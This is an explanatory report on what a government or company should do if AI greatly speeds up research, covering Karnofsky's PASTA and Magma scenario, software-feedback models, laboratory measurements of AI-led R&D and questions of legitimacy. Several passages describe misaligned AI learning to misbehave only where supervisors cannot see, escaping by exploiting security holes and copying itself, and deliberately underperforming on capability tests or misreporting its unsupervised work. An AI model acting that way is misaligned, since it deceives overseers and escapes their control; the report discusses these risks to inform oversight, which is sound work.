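# What a government or company should do if AI lets it greatly speed up science and technology

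## Background: the capability and the question it raises

Artificial intelligence already does part of the work of scientific research. If it comes to do most of that work, the first company or government to have such AI could complete years of research in months while everyone else kept to the old pace. It would then have to decide how fast to go, what to study, whom to include and what to share, and whether it had the right to make those decisions itself. In this report, "the holder" means whichever government or company gains this ability well before others do. "Research acceleration" is the factor by which AI multiplies the pace of research. At tenfold acceleration, eight months would bring more than six years of progress at the old pace.

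### What it means to automate research

In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, coined the term PASTA ("process for automating scientific and technological advancement") for AI that can do all the human work needed to advance science and technology. PASTA could be one system or several that cover the work between them. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that matches people at nearly everything. PASTA is a narrower idea, because an AI could run a whole research programme and still be poor at many other human jobs.

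Karnofsky sketched how developers might build PASTA with the trial-and-error training they already use. In a deliberately unrealistic version, an AI plays a game with the goal of causing scientific progress. It makes moves such as downloading papers and designing experiments, and a panel of human judges scores the results. He thought it more likely that companies would train separate systems for separate roles, such as writing papers or criticising blueprints, then train others to judge whether a paper is original or contains errors, and use manager systems to divide up the work. Companies might even arrive at PASTA without setting out to build it, if products sold for separate purposes eventually covered all the tasks that had needed a person.

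The effect could be large because software isn't scarce the way human minds are. Computers have helped researchers for decades without setting off runaway progress. Karnofsky argues that this is because people still had to supply the ideas, and the number of people grows slowly. A PASTA system could copy itself and run at different speeds. Some copies could work on better and cheaper PASTA systems, which would produce more ideas, and the money from those ideas would fund more copies.

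Speeding up AI research is different from speeding up all of science and technology, and a government or company could do a great deal of one and little of the other. AI research takes place mostly on computers. Much of medicine and engineering has to wait for cells to grow, patients to recover or factories to be built, and faster thinking shortens those waits only in part. So the acceleration may well come first in AI research. An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress that results when AI does the research that produces better AI. A company in the middle of one might have no new drugs or materials yet be months away from systems that could produce them. Explosive progress in science does not depend on an intelligence explosion, however. Karnofsky argued that AI merely as good as people at making more PASTA systems (AI that automates scientific and technological advancement) would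 be enough, even if no system ever redesigned its own mind.

The same training methods create the main technical danger, misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Developers who train by trial and error choose which results to reward but see little of the reasoning behind them. Karnofsky imagined a system that earns rewards whenever its work happens to increase its electricity supply, as advancing technology and making money often do. It might come to seek electricity for its own sake, and nobody would notice the difference until the system was powerful. Penalising bad behaviour does not reliably fix this, because it may teach a system to behave badly only where its supervisors cannot catch it.

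### Caution and competition

Karnofsky (2021), in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, asked what people should do if something like PASTA was on its way, and identified two schools of thought, the "caution" frame and the "competition" frame, which often recommend opposite things.

People in the caution frame worry about how the transition happens. Karnofsky ranked four kinds of transition. The worst is a world that misaligned AI runs for its own purposes. Slightly better is "adversarial technological maturity", in which countries or coalitions already have very advanced technology and race or fight for influence, each afraid that another will entrench itself permanently. A better outcome still is a world in which countries negotiate limits beforehand. In the best, they coordinate well enough to put off every irreversible step while people take a long time to work out what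 future they want. If that ranking is right, the priority is to avoid haste. Karnofsky's suggestions for caution included building trust between the major powers, discouraging governments and investors from pouring money into AI research, and urging AI laboratories to think harder before they publish or scale up their work.

The competition frame focuses on who develops PASTA first, because the country that does so and the people who run the leading projects will make many of the decisions about the resulting technologies. Someone who thinks an authoritarian government would use PASTA to entrench itself has a reason to speed up AI development elsewhere, or to back the laboratory whose leaders seem wisest. Someone in the caution frame would see either step as intensifying the race.

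Karnofsky took both seriously, but feared that competition would get more attention than it deserved. People find beating the bad guys more appealing than avoiding an outcome that is bad for everyone, and they are overconfident about who the good guys are. Work that speeds up a favoured country or company also tends to be lucrative and exciting, and falling behind a rival is easier to picture than misalignment. These are reasons to distrust enthusiasm for competition, but they don't show that it matters little who comes first, and Karnofsky did not say they did.

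The two frames can also combine. A cautious person might want haste now so that one country builds a long lead (the calendar time a rival would need to reach the same point) and can then go slowly. A holder is by definition in roughly that position and has to decide how to use the lead.

Much of the disagreement stems from differing views on how hard it is to prevent misalignment. If it is very hard, rushing raises the chance of the worst outcome, and caution should take priority. If it is easy, whoever develops the technology first will probably be able to use it effectively, so who develops it first matters most. Karnofsky cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. Respondents' estimates of the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future ranged from below 5% to above 95%, with answers nearly everywhere in between.

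### The AI deployment problem

Near the end of the 2021 essay, Karnofsky listed questions he could not answer, including what "we should hope" a government or company would literally do if it gained the ability to speed up science and technology dramatically. He returned to this question in February 2022, in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*. He wrote that the major AI laboratories wanted to do the right thing if they developed such AI and could align it, but had "very little to say about what this would mean". He also wrote that they tended to assume the worst about what anyone else would do in their place.

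Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, used the term "AI deployment problem" for the question of how and when to build and use powerful AI while unsure how safe it is and how close others are to having their own. One of Karnofsky's examples shows why good intentions are not enough to answer it. The head of a laboratory is more than 95% confident that three months of affordable work would produce a "virtual scientist", but making sure the system is aligned would take at least another year. The laboratory has little idea whether its competitors are equally close. Its head could build the system and hope it is aligned, or could approach the competitors or the government, which would require knowing what to show them and what to ask for. Karnofsky knew of no plausible general plan for a laboratory in that position, and of only a handful of people trying to write one.

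Karnofsky did propose a test for any such plan, which is whether its author could announce it in public and still expect others to cooperate. A company that plans to set up a world government by force, on the grounds that it trusts only its own judgement, fails this test because every rival who hears of the plan has a reason to stop the company or do the same first. Karnofsky also did not think a company or government with such an AI could count on asking it what to do, because developers might, for safety's sake, build systems that are good at science but lack broad competence in politics or ethics.

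### Magma and its two risks

In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) described a fictional AI company called Magma, a name he took from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Magma has good reason to think that within a year it can build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable.

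Magma faces what Karnofsky called action risk. It might train powerful AI systems to cure cancer or make money, fail to notice that they have aims of their own, and lose control of them. Such systems might need only internet access to exploit security holes, copy themselves and recruit human helpers. Magma also faces inaction risk. If its leaders decide that the technology is too dangerous to build, someone else may build it, quite possibly with less care.

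Karnofsky has since seen inaction risk more closely as an employee of the AI company Anthropic. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that some of Anthropic's competitors would be delighted if it dropped out of the race, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting. His forecast may be correct, but he works for a company with an interest in continuing.

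*Racing through a minefield*, which Karnofsky published in December 2022, compares the situation to a race in which each runner wants to be ahead and a single mine could endanger them all. In principle, a developer should deploy a system when the risk of holding it back exceeds the risk of using it. Karnofsky added that developers would find this hard to judge fairly, since each tends to believe its own systems are safer than other companies'.

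### The scenario in three phases

Later in 2022 Karnofsky extended the Magma story by adding an International AI Agency (IAIA), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. IAIA tracks projects that might produce transformative AI and acts to censure or shut down the dangerous ones. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty-backed body. In most of the story its influence comes from its reputation. It has attracted very good people, and governments follow its recommendations by default.

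Phase 1 lasts until Magma has a system that is both transformative and reliably aligned. Magma puts most of its effort into alignment. It also guards its model weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run a copy. It seeks deals with competitors, including mergers, so that none of them feels forced to hurry, and it gives away safety techniques and evidence about how large the danger is. IAIA monitors the other developers, presses them to take similar precautions and passes on what Magma has learned. Learning what a frontier system can do may lead careful developers to slow down but careless ones to speed up, so both organisations share some findings only with developers they consider cautious. Karnofsky left open how they would decide which developers qualify.

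In Phase 2, Magma has its safe and powerful system, and the main threat comes from systems built by others. Magma uses its AI to find and patch security holes, watch for signs of dangerous AI activity and do ordinary commercial jobs, so that any misaligned system has to compete with safe ones for money and influence. It keeps improving its AI to stay ahead. IAIA can demand that other developers do as well on alignment tests as they would with the best known methods, and Magma and IAIA might offer some products only to states that accept inspection.

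Karnofsky acknowledged that this might not work. Alignment methods can stop working as systems grow more capable. Attack may be so much easier than defence that a few dangerous systems do catastrophic damage even if most systems are safe. Or the careless developers may outspend the careful ones. In those cases, he would want IAIA to urge governments to suppress dangerous projects wherever they are, by force if necessary.

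Phase 3 begins when misaligned AI is no longer a serious threat anywhere. The remaining danger comes from people, because some governments or groups may try to use the new technology to take power from others and make their rule permanent. Karnofsky pictured two versions of this period. In one, the world still has many governments that mostly respect one another's borders, and developers try to use AI to make people more capable and more concerned for the good of all. In the other, several contenders have a credible chance of dominating the world permanently.

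Karnofsky assumed that Magma and IAIA are good actors in both intent and conduct, and that each sees the other that way. He chose this optimistic setup to bring out as many strategies as possible. With less trust, he said, Magma might fall back on measures that do not need IAIA's help, and IAIA might come to treat Magma as an adversary. The assumption matters a great deal because sharing evidence, accepting monitors and agreeing not to race are all harder when the other side might be lying. Magma also has a fairly good estimate of its own lead in the story, while a real company would have to work this out from poor information.

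His stated goal was modest. He wanted advanced technology to become safe and broadly available, with the same governments overseeing the same populations as before, and any improvement on those governments left to the world as a whole. He hoped that many parties could accept this even if none thought it ideal. This goal is in tension with the darker version of Phase 3, where he suggested that a company like Magma might help some "particular beneficial coalition" gain dominance over world affairs, because the company would then be choosing who governs.

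### Why the question is practical in late 2026

When Karnofsky wrote, an AI that did original research at the highest level was hypothetical. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on 20 November. The same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and is probably longer than all the Lean code people had ever written. By the next day, independent mathematicians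 had verified it with several proof-checkers. These results fall short of PASTA, because Alpöge worked on the proof alongside the AI and because mathematics is close to the ideal case for acceleration, since it needs no laboratory and a machine can check the answer. But they do put top-level research within reach of a few companies, including Anthropic, which now employs Karnofsky, who asked what such a company should do.

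### The decisions a holder faces

Magma is a company, but Karnofsky's original question covered governments too, and the two would start from different places. A government can make law and command armed force, and it may have a mandate from voters, which also makes it more dangerous if its leaders misuse the capability. A company has none of these powers and answers to its owners. Karnofsky pointed out that shareholders could sue an ordinary corporation for holding back a profitable system, even one that put the whole world at risk. Either kind of holder would meet the following decisions, roughly in this order:

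1. How large is the acceleration, in which fields, and how far behind are the rivals?
2. Who has the right to decide what happens next? Having the capability does not by itself confer that right.
3. How can the holder stop anyone, its own leaders included, from using the capability to seize power?
4. Which outsiders should be able to see what is going on inside, and what should they be able to check?
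5. How fast should the holder let its AI improve?
6. Which research should come first, and which results should it withhold?
7. Should a company own and run the capability, or a state, or several states together?
8. What should the holder offer to rival states, what should it ask of them, and what should it do about dangerous projects abroad?
9. How should it share the gains, and with whom?
10. Which decisions would be very hard for later people to undo, and how can the holder keep them open?

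## Measure the acceleration and the lead

Most of a holder's later choices depend on how much AI speeds up its research (the acceleration) and how far ahead of its rivals it is (the lead). The lead limits how long the holder can be careful without falling behind. A company three weeks ahead of a reckless rival, for example, cannot spend a year on safety work and stay in front. The acceleration determines how much research the holder can do in that time and how fast new dangers arrive. At the ordinary pace of research, one drug company often has a six-month lead over another. At ten times that pace, the same six months could become a decisive strategic advantage, which is a technological lead large enough to let its owner override all rivals.

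A government or company that overestimates its lead may slow down for safety and let a careless competitor overtake it, while one that underestimates its lead will rush unnecessarily. If it underestimates the acceleration, its safeguards will lag behind its systems. Boasting of a large acceleration is also risky. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper whose authors include the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, warns that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict.

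### Six months ahead at ten times the pace

Suppose a holder is six months ahead of its rival and does research at ten times the old pace, while the rival keeps to the old pace. In the six months the rival takes to reach the holder's starting point, the holder does research that would have taken 6 × 10 = 60 months at the old pace, so it is then five years ahead. Without the acceleration, it would still be six months ahead.

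Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that a fixed gap in calendar time becomes a much larger gap in capability once AI greatly speeds up AI research. When Cotra wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for about two years, and their products were fairly interchangeable. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company with a few months' lead at the critical point would soon have AI vastly more powerful than anyone else's. The likelihood depends heavily on how quickly improvements in AI speed up further AI research.

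The five-year figure assumes that the acceleration starts at full strength and stays there, that the holder spends its whole lead on research, and that nothing leaks. A three-month halt for safety checks would cut the gain to two and a half years. If the rival stole a copy of the holder's original system after two months, it could start its own tenfold acceleration with the holder only 20 months of old-pace progress ahead. If it stole the newest system, the gap would almost disappear. The example also treats progress as one quantity, but a holder might be five years ahead in software and a few months ahead in medicine.

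Once the rival reaches the point where the holder began to speed up, it may speed up tenfold as well. The gap then stays at five years of progress at the old pace, which now takes six months. It widens only if the holder's speedup has kept growing.

### The feedback model

Better AI does more research, which produces better AI. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work than the last.

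A simple model has both. Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a given stock of chips can do. Then

growth rate of S = c × (research effort)^a × S^(−b)

where c is a constant. The exponent a is the return to effort. It equals 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace, and it is lower if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. Now let AI do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the owner run twice as many AI researchers, so effort is proportional to S, and the equation becomes

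growth rate of S = c × S^(a − b)

If a exceeds b, each doubling of S comes faster than the last. If a − b is 0.2, a doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 87% as long. If a − b is −0.2, the next doubling takes about 115% as long. The difference compounds quickly. If the first doubling takes six months in each case, the times are as follows.

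| a − b | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87% as long | 2.9 years |
| 0 | the same | 5 years |
| −0.2 | 115% as long | 10.1 years |

Taken literally, the equation reaches infinity in just under four years for the first row. No real software could do that, so the equation must stop holding at some point, and nobody knows how far off the limits are.

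The ratio of a to b can be estimated from data on the years when people did the research. If software improved at a steady rate over those years, growth in effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty, so a/b equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, takes this approach. For language models, it draws on an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard halved about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. A rougher estimate is that the cost of running a model of a given quality has halved every 3.6 months, though part of that reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Forethought settles on a halving time of about six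 months for both and concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would make a greater than b.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), estimate the ratio at about 1.2, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. The central estimate is above 1, which suggests that progress would accelerate, but the range extends well below 1, so the evidence doesn't establish this. The speed also depends on a − b, which the ratio alone doesn't determine. With a ratio of 1.2, a − b is 0.2 if b is 1, but 0.1 if b is 0.5.

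These estimates may also be too high because computing power grew enormously over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to extra researchers may have come from extra experiments. A government or company with a fixed stock of chips would then get less progress from adding researchers than the history suggests. Training each new generation of AI can also take months. Forethought expects both obstacles to slow progress but not necessarily to stop the acceleration, because better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs. These savings shorten the wait only if a developer uses them to train the same model faster, rather than to train a larger model in the same time.

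Assuming a fixed stock of chips is a simplification. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds two slower feedback loops to the software loop, in which AI improves chip design and then chip manufacturing. A company with good software but no chip factories could run only the software loop by itself, while a government could direct factories to support all three.

### What the laboratories have measured

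The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. In August, by the company's count, AI led 26% of its internal AI research and development, meaning that AI did most of the work from high-level instructions while people supervised. Five months earlier, according to GovAI, the figure was 1%.

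The Chinese technology site IT之家 described how Anthropic measured AI's role in its internal work in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy rated AI's involvement from AL0 (none) to AL5 (no human involvement). No category reached AL5, but AI at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work.

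A jump from 1% to 26% in five months is striking, but it is a share of tasks and doesn't directly measure speed. If AI did 26% of the work on a project instantly and the rest went as slowly as before, the project would take 74% as long, an acceleration of about 1.35. A tenfold acceleration would mean removing 90% of the elapsed time. As AI speeds up the other work, the steps that still need a person or a long computer run soon take up most of the remaining time. It also matters that Claude graded work done by Claude.

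Anthropic's direct estimates of its speedup are much lower than tenfold. Its August 2026 risk report said its research was significantly faster than before but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Staff surveys are a weak basis for such estimates. In one, Anthropic employees reported a 50% gain in productivity, but 27% of their work with Claude was on tasks they would otherwise have skipped, some of which may be useful without bringing the next model any closer. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, criticised the survey behind Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and broad questions. METR's earlier research had also found that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated.

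Other tests look at particular parts of research. One measures how long a task AI can finish reliably on its own. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that this rose from about four minutes of work for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and that the doubling time has fallen from seven months to four. By September 2026, according to GovAI, OpenAI's systems were routinely finishing research tasks that would take its staff days.

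Long tasks can be routine, so judgement should be tested separately. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended safety problem for more than 800 hours in total, at a computing cost of about $18,000. They closed 97% of a performance gap, while two researchers had closed 23% of it in a week. Anthropic also compared Claude's choice of next step with a researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. If "matched" means "agreed with", this measure can't show whether Claude's judgement is better than the researcher's, because it counts every disagreement against Claude.

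Google DeepMind's evidence on acceleration is mixed. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI has automated some components. According to figures from that report in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI writes more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, and the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. Yet around 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions.

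In an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the recent gains and in the release of four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, points out that the phrase "recursive self-improvement" was the *Financial Times*'s, that Kavukcuoglu is never directly quoted using it, and that the interview gave no figure for the gain.

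The two statements may both be accurate. They were made several weeks apart, releases can be frequent without research getting faster, and AI can be a major factor in a modest overall speedup. But the company had different incentives each time. A safety report that found rapid acceleration would invite new restrictions, whereas Kavukcuoglu was speaking while investors worried about Alphabet's plan to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year. Speeding up one component can have a much smaller effect on the whole. Faisal reports that in 2025, DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve sped up a key part of Gemini's software by 23%, which shortened training by about 1%.

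AI researchers disagree about where automating their work will lead. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of leading laboratories. Laboratory staff see unreleased systems, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans. The sample may lean towards people who take the idea seriously, as 157 others were invited but did not take part.

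### The spread to other sciences

Even a tenfold acceleration in AI research would not bring tenfold progress everywhere. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that it would come close. In "From AGI to Superintelligence", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that superintelligent AI would soon solve robotics and make dramatic leaps in other sciences "within years", and that rapid industrial growth would follow.

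In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the more moderate claim that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that the total work AI systems could do is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour. This hardly affects total research effort while AI's contribution is small, but once AI does as much research as people do, the total begins to grow at something like AI's rate. More chips and ordinary software progress could supply this growth without an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for diminishing returns and the need for physical experiments, but think the increase in effort is large enough to outweigh them. They add that institutions would not speed up to match, even though a tenfold pace would have compressed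 the events of the Second World War into about seven months.

The main obstacles are the physical waits for cells, patients and factories, and the time regulators take. If a drug takes two years to design and eight years to test, trial and approve, designing it ten times as fast cuts the total from ten years to 8.2, an acceleration of about 1.2 times. Testing is hard to shorten because some side effects appear only after years. Computing power is another limit, because physics and climate simulations compete with AI research for the same chips. A holder that moves computing power to these simulations slows its own feedback loop.

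Some of these delays matter less than they appear to. Better designs fail less often, and a laboratory can run many trials side by side, so a field might produce several times as many new drugs even if each still took eight years. Simulation can replace some experiments when scientists already understand the underlying process well. Governments and companies differ most in how they can deal with regulatory delays. A government can rewrite its approval rules, but it might remove protections people need. A company has to persuade a regulator that may have no comparable AI to check the evidence.

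Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing a method from spreading it through the economy, and argue that the speed of the spread depends on how fast people, organisations and laws change. Electric motors brought factories little benefit for decades, until owners redesigned their buildings and ways of working around them. On this view, AI could greatly speed up discovery while hospitals and factories adopted the results no faster than usual. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes a related disagreement about AI research itself. Some observers see the use of AI to build AI as the start of a feedback loop, while others see it as an ordinary change of tools, like replacing paper with spreadsheets.

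The history of electricity is good evidence about how benefits spread through a whole economy, but weaker evidence about a holder's own power, because a company or army can use its own discoveries without waiting for others to adopt them. Some discoveries, such as new ways to break into computers, don't even require a factory. A holder could therefore have an alarming advantage in a few fields years before ordinary people saw much change, so it should estimate the acceleration separately for each field.

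### Estimating the lead

Rivals do not publish their position, so the lead is harder to measure than the acceleration. One method is to list past milestones, such as the first system to finish a day-long software task, and record when the holder and each rival reached them. The gaps give a range for the present lead. Release dates are a poor substitute, since a company may use a system internally for months before selling it. A holder that compares its unreleased system with a rival's public one will nearly always overestimate its lead. Half of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear view expected laboratories to keep research-capable models to themselves, most often because releasing them could help competitors.

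A company can supplement this with papers, job advertisements and what new employees can lawfully tell it. A government can also use intelligence agencies and order companies under its jurisdiction to report what they have. But a government that rents its AI from a contractor depends on that contractor to estimate its own acceleration. When measuring their lead, both companies and governments need to consider how long it would take someone to steal what they have, as well as how long a rival would need to develop it. One that is two years ahead may have a lead of only a few weeks if its security is poor.

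### Indicators, and signs that an estimate is wrong

No single measure is enough, and each fails in its own way.

| Indicator | What a rise suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research tasks that AI leads | Fewer steps wait for people | The few remaining steps may take most of the time |
| Length of task that AI completes alone | AI can carry whole projects | Evaluators run out of tasks long enough to test it |
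| Results per unit of experimental computing | A fixed stock of chips goes further | Test tasks are tidier than real research |
| Capability gained per month, after allowing for extra computing power | Research itself is faster | Old tests stop registering gains |
| Time from idea to tested result, in each science | The acceleration is spreading | Researchers pick the easy problems first |

GovAI also proposes that companies report how they divide their research spending and whether they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. Both help explain changes in the other figures, such as a slowdown in progress because a company has moved chips from research to serving customers.

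The best protection against self-deception is to make dated predictions. A holder that believes its research runs at ten times the old pace should expect each month to bring about ten months of progress on the old trend. If three months in a row bring two months' worth each, the true figure is closer to two, even if the staff feel it is higher. The holder should also check whether more chips explain an apparent speed-up. Flat scores can mislead too. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations have saturated and no longer register gains, so a company relying on them could miss an acceleration that had already begun. A holder should look for acceleration before research is fully automated because, as METR pointed out in its review, research can speed up a great deal while people still do part of it.

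The holder usually learns that it has misjudged its lead when something surprises it. If a rival announces a result that the holder thought was still a year away, the holder should shorten its estimate of every other gap with that rival too. If the result also resembles the holder's own unpublished work, the holder should suspect a leak.

A misaligned AI system could distort the measurements by deliberately underperforming on tests of its research ability or by misreporting how much work it did unsupervised. A government or company that uses AI to grade AI should have people regrade a random sample, and should time some projects with the AI switched off.

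## Establish who has the right to decide

A government or company that knows how far ahead it is may still have no right to use that lead as it likes. Whether it can act, whether the result would be good, and whether it may impose that result on other people are separate questions. The last is a question of legitimacy, which is the right to make decisions that bind others.

Suppose a company's AI designs a gene drive, a genetic change that nearly all of a mosquito's offspring inherit, so that it spreads through the wild population on its own. The gene drive wipes out the species that carry malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year. The company releases its mosquitoes in one country, they cross into neighbouring countries, and malaria disappears. The company was able to do this and the result was good, but it never asked the people who live there, no court or parliament had a chance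 to stop it, and nobody can reverse it now. If the company had misjudged the ecology, those people would have suffered the consequences.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, uses the philosopher David Estlund's term "expert/boss fallacy" for the error of thinking that knowing best is enough to give someone the right to decide. A surgeon may know better than a patient which operation would help, but still needs permission to operate. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI, that even a technically correct decision loses legitimacy without due process.

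### Where the right could come from

Political theorists have traced legitimacy to several sources. One is consent, since people are bound by what they agreed to. Another is fair procedure. John Rawls thought power legitimate only when its use rests on principles that all reasonable citizens could endorse, for reasons they can understand, while Jürgen Habermas wanted laws to come from discussion among free and equal people. A third is accountability, which requires decision-makers to disclose what they do, answer questions about it and face penalties. Under Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, accountability must be especially strict, because someone with unchecked power over others dominates them even without using it. A fourth source is good results. Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do, provided they can judge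 its record.

| Source | Company | Elected government | Unelected government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Customers and staff sign contracts; outsiders have agreed to nothing | Citizens consent loosely, by taking part in elections | Citizens may go along, but often cannot safely refuse |
| Fair procedure | Boards follow company law, which mainly protects owners | Strong if leaders go through the legislature and courts, weak if they act by decree | Officials may consult widely, but they choose whom to hear |
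| Accountability | Owners can replace managers, and courts can punish lawbreaking | Voters, legislators and judges can act, unless secrecy keeps them ignorant | Insiders may remove a leader; the public usually cannot |
| Good results | Possible, but the company profits from judging itself favourably | Possible, and elections test them roughly | Often the main claim to rule, and a weak one once people dispute the results |

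An elected government has the strongest claim to decide, but winning an election doesn't authorise everything it does afterwards. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment on safety. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that it recommends internal controls and outside audits, but the audit reports would go to each company's own board, and no public authority is given the power to receive them or impose penalties. The president's signature gave the arrangement some democratic backing but very little accountability.

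Foreigners have no vote in any of these systems. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) describes the main dangers of advanced AI as harms to people other than those responsible, including people in other countries and later generations. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) gives the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence but shares the risk, and concludes that fairness entitles her to share the benefits too. That would improve her position, but she would still have had no chance to refuse the risk. Asking for her government's consent would help only to the extent that it represents her.

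A company might reply that it forces nothing on anyone, since people can decline to buy its products. According to *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025), a critic would have to show that the rules built into an AI can coerce users, that this coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic process would justify it, and that rule by experts could not. This is hard to show for a chatbot that customers can stop using. It is easier to show for the mosquitoes, because the neighbours cannot opt out. Even then, the claim about experts is open to dispute, since an independent scientific panel might protect the neighbours better than a vote.

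### The case against company leaders

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development and proposing regulations. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry shape its own regulation. Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In Karpf's view, its proposals all benefited Anthropic, and the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. Karpf wants government enforcement instead, and compares voluntary monitors inside AI companies to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

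Karpf's argument about motives is a good reason to give someone other than Anthropic the final say over the proposals. It doesn't show that the proposals are bad, because a rule can benefit Anthropic and still protect everyone else. Amodei has expressed some of the same unease, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Deeply Uncomfortable' With Unelected Tech Elites Shaping AI* (2025).

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025) that executives who warn of catastrophe cast themselves as the only people responsible enough to prevent it. He argues that talk of extinction makes public debate look like a luxury. In his view, people can judge what AI should be for without understanding how engineers train it, just as they discuss transport policy without understanding engines.

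O'Sullivan's best evidence comes from OpenAI, whose board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while the directors who had opposed him resigned. The board may have judged badly, but if staff and a major investor can overturn its decision within days, outsiders can't rely on it to restrain the company. O'Sullivan also doubted that superintelligence was coming, but his argument about authority doesn't depend on that doubt and becomes more pressing if he was wrong.

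### When waiting does harm

Delaying a life-saving technology to consult people also causes deaths. If the mosquitoes would prevent every death from malaria, a three-month delay would cause about 150,000. Bostrom and colleagues note that the speed of progress could determine whether some people live long enough for AI to extend their lives. Judged by results alone, the delay is worthwhile only if it prevents more deaths than it causes, for instance by catching a flaw that has a 10% chance of killing two million people. Someone who believes that the neighbours' right to decide justifies the delay even without such a flaw should be willing to defend accepting those deaths.

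Constitutions have long allowed for decisions that cannot wait. Rost describes how Rome appointed a dictator in an extreme emergency, with full authority for at most six months and a duty to preserve the existing constitution. In 458 BC Cincinnatus took the office, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost argues that this worked because the dictator had only a limited advantage over other Romans, who could punish him if he refused to step down. When those conditions weaken, emergency powers tend to spread and persist, as the philosopher Giorgio Agamben argued they did during the twentieth century.

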